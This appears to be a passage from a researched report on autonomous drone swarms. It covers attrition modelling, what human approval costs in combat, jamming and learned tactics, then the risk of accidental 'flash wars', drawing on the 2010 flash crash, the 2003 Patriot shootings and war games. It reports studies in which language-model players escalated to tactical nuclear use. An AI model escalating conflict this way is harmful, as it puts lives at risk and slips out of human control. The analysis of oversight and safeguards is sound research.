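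Under the same formula, if human approval halved the defenders' rate of fire, they would need about 52 per cent more drones to compensate, compared with 41 per cent under the square law. Alternatively, they could keep the same number of drones and extend their weapons' range by a little under a quarter of the attackers' range.

Range also produced the sharpest change in the study. When the range of the defenders' weapons fell below a critical value, the attackers' effective size rose by a factor of ten to 100, probably because the attackers could steer around the defenders while staying out of reach. Faster decisions would be of little use to defenders whose weapons could not reach the attackers.

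These numbers come from one simulated battle, and Clark and colleagues don't claim that they hold generally. Other models can give very different answers. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) reports a critical number of 21 defenders under one model, but a number at least comparable to the size of the attacking swarm under two others. In a case with stronger attackers, those two models gave 65 and 52 defenders. That gap is about as large as the whole effect of a ten-second delay in Lanchester's model, so the figure of 20 extra drones shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

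### Sharing out the targets

In the 40-against-40 battle, each drone fired at the nearest enemy. Drones waste fewer shots when they divide the targets among themselves. Suppose two drones fire at the same target and each has an even chance of destroying it. Together they destroy 0.75 targets on average, compared with one if they fire at different targets. If each shot had only a one-in-ten chance, the averages would be 0.19 and 0.2, so dividing the targets matters most when weapons are accurate.

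Clark and colleagues report, without giving figures, that shared assignment also improved results in the academies' tournament, as did flying to where the target would be instead of where it was. In their own simulation of a similar method, attackers scatter in random directions. The method assigns the nearest defender to the attacker that has flown furthest, then the nearest defender still free to the next furthest, and so on. The drones repeat the assignment at every moment, which requires perfect communication or perfect knowledge of the battle.

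Planning whole routes in advance did even better. In one case, the simple method used all ten defenders, while the optimised plan caught every attacker with five. In early results, increasing the attackers eightfold required about four times as many defenders with the simple method but only twice as many with optimised routes. But the calculation may be too slow for a real fight, and it depends on the attackers flying straight at constant speed.

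Reassigning targets can cause a collision even without an enemy. An early version of Borghoff and colleagues' software kept assigning the intruder to whichever aircraft was nearest. As the intruder moved, two aircraft received the order, flew to the same point and collided. The researchers fixed this by assigning each target only once.

Under any of these methods, a person can still approve the targets.

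### When jamming cuts the links

A swarm that cannot communicate may have to fall back on attacking the nearest enemy. If jamming leaves 100 drones firing in pairs at the same targets, and each shot has an even chance of hitting, they destroy enemies a quarter more slowly than if each drone had its own target. By the square law, 100 unjammed drones would beat them with 50 left. This loss of coordination would hurt the swarm almost as much as holding fire for ten seconds.

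Clark and colleagues studied the value of communication in an underwater search in which some vehicles are lost. Each vehicle searches its own strip and can share data with a neighbour when the two are close. If one is lost, the others know what it had found and can take over the rest of its strip. Without communication, the fleet needed roughly three times as many vehicles to search 20 per cent of the area, and about ten times as many to search 80 per cent. These ratios can't be assumed to hold in air combat, but they suggest that communication is most valuable when a task requires nearly complete success, as stopping an attack does.

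Jamming also strengthens the case against human approval during the fight. The links between neighbouring drones are usually shorter than the link to the operator, so they are harder to jam, and a swarm may lose contact with its commander first. An approval given before contact with the enemy would remain valid, but the commander could no longer call off the attack. No model of attrition includes the value of being able to do so.

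### Tactics that software learns

People wrote the movement rules in Clark and colleagues' battle. A side might gain more from removing people if software could discover better rules on its own. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward.

*A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation* (Demir and Ure, 2022) used this method to direct one simulated swarm against another, with 100 drones against 50 and then 50 against 50. The program chose how many groups to form, where each should head and how widely it should spread, but it did not steer individual drones. Its swarm eliminated the opposing one in all three scenarios shown.

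The program's tactics changed with the reward. When it earned a reward only for eliminating the enemy, it sent two fast groups to attack a second wave while another fought the first. When it also earned a reward for outnumbering the enemy locally, it kept the swarm together and dealt with the first wave before the second, the kind of concentration of force that Lanchester described. The researchers could explain the swarm's tactics, which their choice of reward had shaped, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that learned tactics must be incomprehensible.

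The battle also differed greatly from real combat, because it took place on a flat map that the program could see in full, and no aircraft flew. According to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), developers train in simulation because data from real aircraft is scarce, costly and often classified, and a program's skills carry over only as far as the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons resemble real ones. The paper adds that work on larger formations still rewards each aircraft individually, so the training does not encourage aircraft to help one another.

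Some skills learned in simulation carry over to real aircraft. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, rewarded simulated drones only for winning races against each other. The drones learned to overtake and block, and their skills transferred to real flight more reliably than those of drones trained alone to follow the course. They also coped to some degree with opponents they had not trained against. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, the pursuer's software was trained in simulation and then flew a real drone with no further training. But a race has an agreed course and no weapons, and the interception test used a single real drone indoors, with a computer on the ground doing the calculations.

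Armies can use learned tactics and still require human approval. The program in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) ranks incoming drones by threat and gives the list to an operator, who can approve or change it. The paper doesn't model how the drones fly, so it tests only how well the program chooses targets, not whether defenders could hit them.

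### What the models leave out

In all of these battles between swarms, every drone correctly identifies hostile aircraft. Suppose instead that the faster side sometimes destroys its own drones by mistake, while the slower side spends its ten seconds identifying aircraft and then makes no such errors. With Lanchester's equations slightly modified to include these mistakes, the fight is even when about 15 per cent of the drones that the faster side destroys are its own, and the slower side wins when the share is higher.

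Decoys can have a larger effect. If the faster side fires half its shots at decoys, it destroys only ten real drones during the ten-second delay. If the slower side uses the delay to identify the enemy's decoys and then ignores them, it wins with 56 drones left. These calculations favour human judgement because they assume that people identify every drone correctly, and no experiment has shown that they would do so in ten seconds.

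Borghoff and colleagues tested deception by feeding their software false radar, radio and camera reports of an intruder that did not exist. The software confirmed the threat in all ten runs of each version. It sent an aircraft whenever the simulated supervisor approved and never when the supervisor refused. Within the decision software, only the supervisor's refusal kept the aircraft from being sent, and those refusals were scripted. A real person looking at the same false reports might well have approved.

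The battle models also give every drone unlimited ammunition and ignore reserves. The faster side's 60 survivors could only draw with 60 fresh drones, so a side with more drones in reserve might lose the first exchange but still win the battle. Fast, unchecked fire could also waste ammunition on poor shots.

Most of the simulated opponents also do not learn. The defenders that lost the 40-against-40 battle would head for the middle of the attacking swarm every time, but a human team could change that rule before the next flight. Georgia Tech's engineers did this kind of work at the airfield in 2017. In a long war, the side that corrects its software sooner may gain more than the side that saves a few seconds in each fight. If the enemy reacts within seconds, however, the advantage would go to whichever swarm could adapt during the fight without waiting for its engineers.

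### A field trial of human approval

Researchers could measure the value of removing human approval by flying two swarms against each other with the same aircraft, simulated weapons and software. One swarm would always attack without approval. The other would fly under four arrangements, in random order, that differ only in what it must wait for before attacking.

| Arrangement | What it would measure |
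|---|---|
| No approval | Whether the two sides are otherwise equal |
| One approval before contact, with a chance to recall the swarm | The cost of human authority over the whole attack |
| A person approves each target | The combined effect of human delay and human judgement |
| A timer imposes the same delay on each target, with no person | The cost of delay alone |

The comparison between the last two arrangements matters most. If the side with a timer lost more often than the side with a person, human judgement would be making up for some of the delay it caused. If both sides lost equally often, human approval would be adding delay without improving the results.

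The airspace would have to contain decoys and friendly drones as well as enemies, and the aircraft would have to detect them with their own sensors instead of receiving everyone's GPS position. The researchers would repeat the battles with long and short warning, and with and without jamming. They would count wrongful attacks, ammunition used and damage to the defended unit as well as victories, because a swarm could win while shooting down the aircraft it was meant to protect. Both teams would be free to change their tactics between flights.

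Such a trial would need many more flights than the three matches of 2017. If removing human approval raised a side's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, researchers would need nearly 50 battles under one set of conditions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Testing every combination of conditions in the air would be too expensive. Researchers could simulate them all first, then fly those for which the models' predictions differ most on whether requiring approval causes a side to lose.

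## What happens when opposing autonomous forces misread each other

In the simulated battles, both sides meant to fight from the start, but automated forces might also start a fight that neither government wants. Suppose two swarms have orders to defend themselves, and one misclassifies a harmless movement as an attack and fires. The other swarm correctly classifies the shot as an attack and fires back. After the first mistake, every drone works as designed, and the fight can grow before anyone learns how it began.

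Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" in American markets on May 6, 2010. In Foreign Policy (2018), he wrote that regulators manage such risks with circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share if its price moves too quickly, but that battlefields have nothing similar. He told 80,000 Hours that people can't intervene in trades that take milliseconds. In *Four Battlegrounds* he warned that people might still choose whether to start a war but be unable to control its escalation or end it when they wanted, though he thought this unlikely in the near or middle term.

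### The crash of May 6, 2010

By 2:30 that afternoon, worries about European government debt had helped push the Dow Jones index down about 2.5 per cent, and many investors were holding back. The crash started in the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The table draws on the regulators' findings, as summarised in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash*.

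| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very rapidly, sold contracts they had just bought. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell about 3 per cent. |
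| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The fast traders bought and resold more than 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7 per cent. |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's computer automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed. The price steadied, then began to recover. |
| 3:08 | The price was nearly back to its level before the crash. |

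Kirilenko and colleagues compared every E-mini futures trade on the day of the 2010 flash crash with those of the previous three days. They found that the fast traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. This is the best part of Scharre's comparison between the crash and an accidental war between autonomous weapons, because the programs could cause a crash together without malfunctioning.

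An automatic rule stopped the fall without anyone having to notice the problem first. During the five-second pause, traders could place or cancel orders but no trade could go through, which gave buyers time to return. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising.

People did less well in the second part of the crash, which hit individual shares. Many firms' systems had shut themselves down, and staff had to decide whether to resume trading. Some wondered whether the prices were errors, and others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. So many withdrew that some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. These people had minutes to decide and still did not know what was happening, so the crash is evidence about human comprehension as well as speed.

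### Why a battlefield has no exchange

The Chicago exchange could stop everyone at once because all E-mini trades passed through its computer. Nobody can stop two opposing armies that way, and a side that pauses alone may lose heavily. In the earlier calculation with two swarms of 100 drones, a swarm that held its fire for five seconds lost ten drones and went on to lose the battle. The exchanges also cancelled the more than 20,000 trades furthest from normal prices, but a missile strike cannot be reversed.

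In other ways a drone fight should be easier to stop than a market crash. A contract can change hands many times in a few seconds, but a drone has to fly to its target and can be destroyed only once. The market seized up when traders left because it needed buyers, whereas a fight ends if one side withdraws and the other does not pursue. The crash can't show how likely a flash war is or how fast it would spread.

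### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Past accidents with automated weapons are evidence of how a flash war might begin. On the night of March 22, 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both airmen aboard.

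The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The jet's identification system had probably lost power without the airmen knowing. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. They had also been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

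Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. According to Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, this precaution failed when electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile searched for a target that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it. The officer either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do.

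The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board wanted operators to have more control. An army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had already recommended manual operation and urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units". The term probably meant batteries cut off from headquarters, like the one that shot down the Tornado.

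Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18 per cent of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, because there were so few enemy missiles to shoot at. On a border at peace, real attacks would be rarer still, so most alarms could be false even if the software seldom made mistakes.

The accidents did not set off a chain of attacks. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but the battery did not fire back. After the F-18's loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles during the campaign. The coalition could impose this halt because it controlled its own forces, whereas two enemies would have to agree to one.

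### War games with autonomous forces

Unlike friendly-fire accidents, war games can show how opponents respond to each other. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory study by the research institute RAND. The players managed a conflict involving AI and autonomous systems, and set their machines to different levels of autonomy to signal their resolve. The machines' speed led to escalation the players had not intended, though a single game can't show how often this would happen.

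A commander who hands control to machines may hope to convince an enemy that their side won't back down. But Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander, writes in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that a rival can't readily check a system's level of autonomy. Handing over control might therefore risk automatic escalation without deterring anyone.

Recent games have used language models as players. Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three leading models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, according to an essay by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie in War on the Rocks. Panda and Reddie suspect that the models had learned from strategic writing that dwells on threats and escalation.

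League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border dispute between two nuclear states, Red and Blue, and got a very different result from Payne's. The AI players avoided war when they set their own aims, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the players write their own moves, whereas Payne supplied a menu, so they can't say which difference between the studies mattered.

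These models played governments and had no drone fight to manage in seconds, but the result is still a reason to look closely at the orders a swarm receives. The same false alarm could lead to very different outcomes depending on whether a swarm has been told to "keep intruders out" or "report intruders."

### A false alarm at a disputed border

Suppose two states each patrol their own side of a disputed border with 20 armed drones under defensive orders. The western drones may destroy any foreign drone that crosses, and the eastern drones may fire on any swarm that attacks them.

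| Time | What the machines do | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Days before | – | Keep the patrols several kilometres apart, and require two kinds of sensor to confirm a crossing |
| 0 seconds | Interference shifts a western drone's satellite position by 200 metres, and its software wrongly concludes that an eastern drone has crossed | Check the position on a ground radar |
| 10 seconds | The western drone shoots the eastern one down | Refuse approval beforehand, or veto the shot |
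| 12 seconds | The eastern drones fire back at the whole western swarm, which responds | Recall one swarm and telephone the other side |
| 90 seconds | The eastern base automatically launches 50 more drones; western software classifies this as a mass attack and proposes a missile strike on the launch trucks, which have crews | Stop the launch, or refuse the strike |

The best chance to intervene comes before the first shot, but the western supervisor has only ten seconds and may see no reason to doubt the software. How many drones a later recall would save depends on how quickly the weapons destroy them. At the attrition rate assumed in the earlier Lanchester calculation, the two swarms would lose about 45 per cent of their remaining drones in the first 30 seconds of fighting and 70 per cent in the first minute. At the rate in the academies' tournament, which was roughly a hundredth as high,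 they would probably lose none in the first minute.

Both commanders would then have genuine records to support blaming the other side. The western log would show an intruder, and the eastern video would show an unprovoked attack.

Until the missile strike, the two states have lost only machines. An officer who must approve any strike on ground targets can still ask what happened first, but if software also controls the missiles, a faulty satellite reading could kill people within a few minutes. Whether the clash becomes a war therefore depends more on how many higher-level decisions, such as missile launches, are automated than on how fast the drones fight.

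An officer might also approve the strike. Shugart argues that modern naval combat rewards whichever side attacks effectively first, and a commander who expects to lose the trucks might reason the same way. People have made such mistakes even when events moved much more slowly. In 1964, bad weather and false radar returns led American forces to believe that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them in the Gulf of Tonkin. The attack, which Shugart says was apparently "completely imaginary", helped draw the United States into open war.

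### Whether losing drones makes restraint easier

Governments have so far reacted mildly to the loss of single drones. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a planned strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft collided with an American MQ-9 drone, which crashed in the Black Sea. The United States protested but did not strike back.

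In 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided, killing the Chinese pilot, and China detained the American crew. The two countries still avoided fighting, but if both aircraft had been drones, nobody would have died or been detained. Shugart calls drones a stabilising "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, because a state can use or lose one without risking lives.

But governments had hours or days to respond to these incidents, and no swarm was returning fire in the meantime. States may also be more willing to shoot down drones because they are cheap, so there could be more incidents even if each is less serious. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, so a state that sends only drones might invite a challenge.

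Designers can also program swarms to show restraint. The Patriot crew thought a missile was heading for them, whereas a swarm can risk losing a drone to find out whether an attack is real. If the eastern drones had been ordered to withdraw after a first loss and wait for instructions, the border fight might have ended after 12 seconds. Under that rule, the eastern swarm would lose more drones if the attack was real, and the rule would work only if the western drones left them alone as they withdrew. According to the RAND study, machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals of this kind, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

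Political leaders may keep autonomous weapons out of a tense situation. Harvard's Belfer Center expects American policymakers to limit these weapons if China blockades Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation. But Shugart thinks both sides would abandon such limits under the pressure of large-scale combat.

### Safeguards between rivals

A state can limit where and how long its swarm operates and give it a recall signal, but these measures do little to reassure a rival who doesn't know about them, and jamming can block the recall. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes battlefield circuit breakers, which would automatically restrict AI-driven operations when fighting became too intense. A state could also adopt these without a rival's agreement, but an enemy who discovered the threshold could deliberately exceed it to switch off the state's swarm.

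Agreements between rivals have a mixed but useful record. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement made collisions between American and Soviet ships rarer and less serious, although Soviet warships still bumped American ones in the 1980s. India and China's agreement to limit weapons along their border did not prevent deadly clashes from 2020 onward, but the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns.

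Shugart wants to extend American agreements with China to cover drones. His proposals include possible exclusion zones for armed drones, standard signals, a way to announce that one side has lost control of a drone, and a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard. He prefers rules about what the other side can see, such as a drone's position, speed and markings. But a rival can't inspect the instruction that matters most in the border scenario, which is when to open fire.

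In a war game by CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution, the United States and China both deployed large uncrewed forces in a crisis in the South China Sea in about 2030. The players concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules even if China refused, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart thinks the United States would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its drones that way anyway. He concedes that either side might set the rules aside in a severe crisis, and his proposals would allow this.

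States have adopted only parts of this. A 2014 code for naval encounters in the western Pacific mentions uncrewed aircraft, but Shugart says it needs updating for full autonomy. In early 2024 the UN's shipping and aviation agencies were still drafting proposals for uncrewed craft. That November, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No public agreement between rivals appears to specify what their armed swarms must do when they meet.

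### How to measure the danger

Whether a false alarm spreads depends on *m*, the average number of further attacks that each attack provokes. If *m* is below 1, one mistaken attack leads on average to 1/(1 − *m*) attacks, including the first. That means two attacks if *m* is 0.5 and ten if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is above 1, the exchange can grow until the drones run out or somebody stops it.

Researchers could estimate *m* by asking two teams to write defensive rules independently. The teams' swarms would patrol side by side, first in simulation and then with real aircraft and simulated weapons, while the researchers secretly inserted false identifications. If nearly all of these led to no more than one or two shots, even under jamming, the risk would look small. If rules that had seemed safe in each team's own tests repeatedly caused runaway fights, Scharre's comparison with the market would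 be much stronger.

Armed forces would also need to record how often their software mistakes a neighbour's drone for an attacker. If patrols met 100 times a day and one meeting in 20,000 led to a mistaken shot, such a shot would occur about every 200 days. That might be tolerable if a person had to approve the launch of reserves and any strike on the ground, and if supervisors in exercises usually refused mistaken requests. It would be far more dangerous if missile batteries took their targets directly from the swarm's software.
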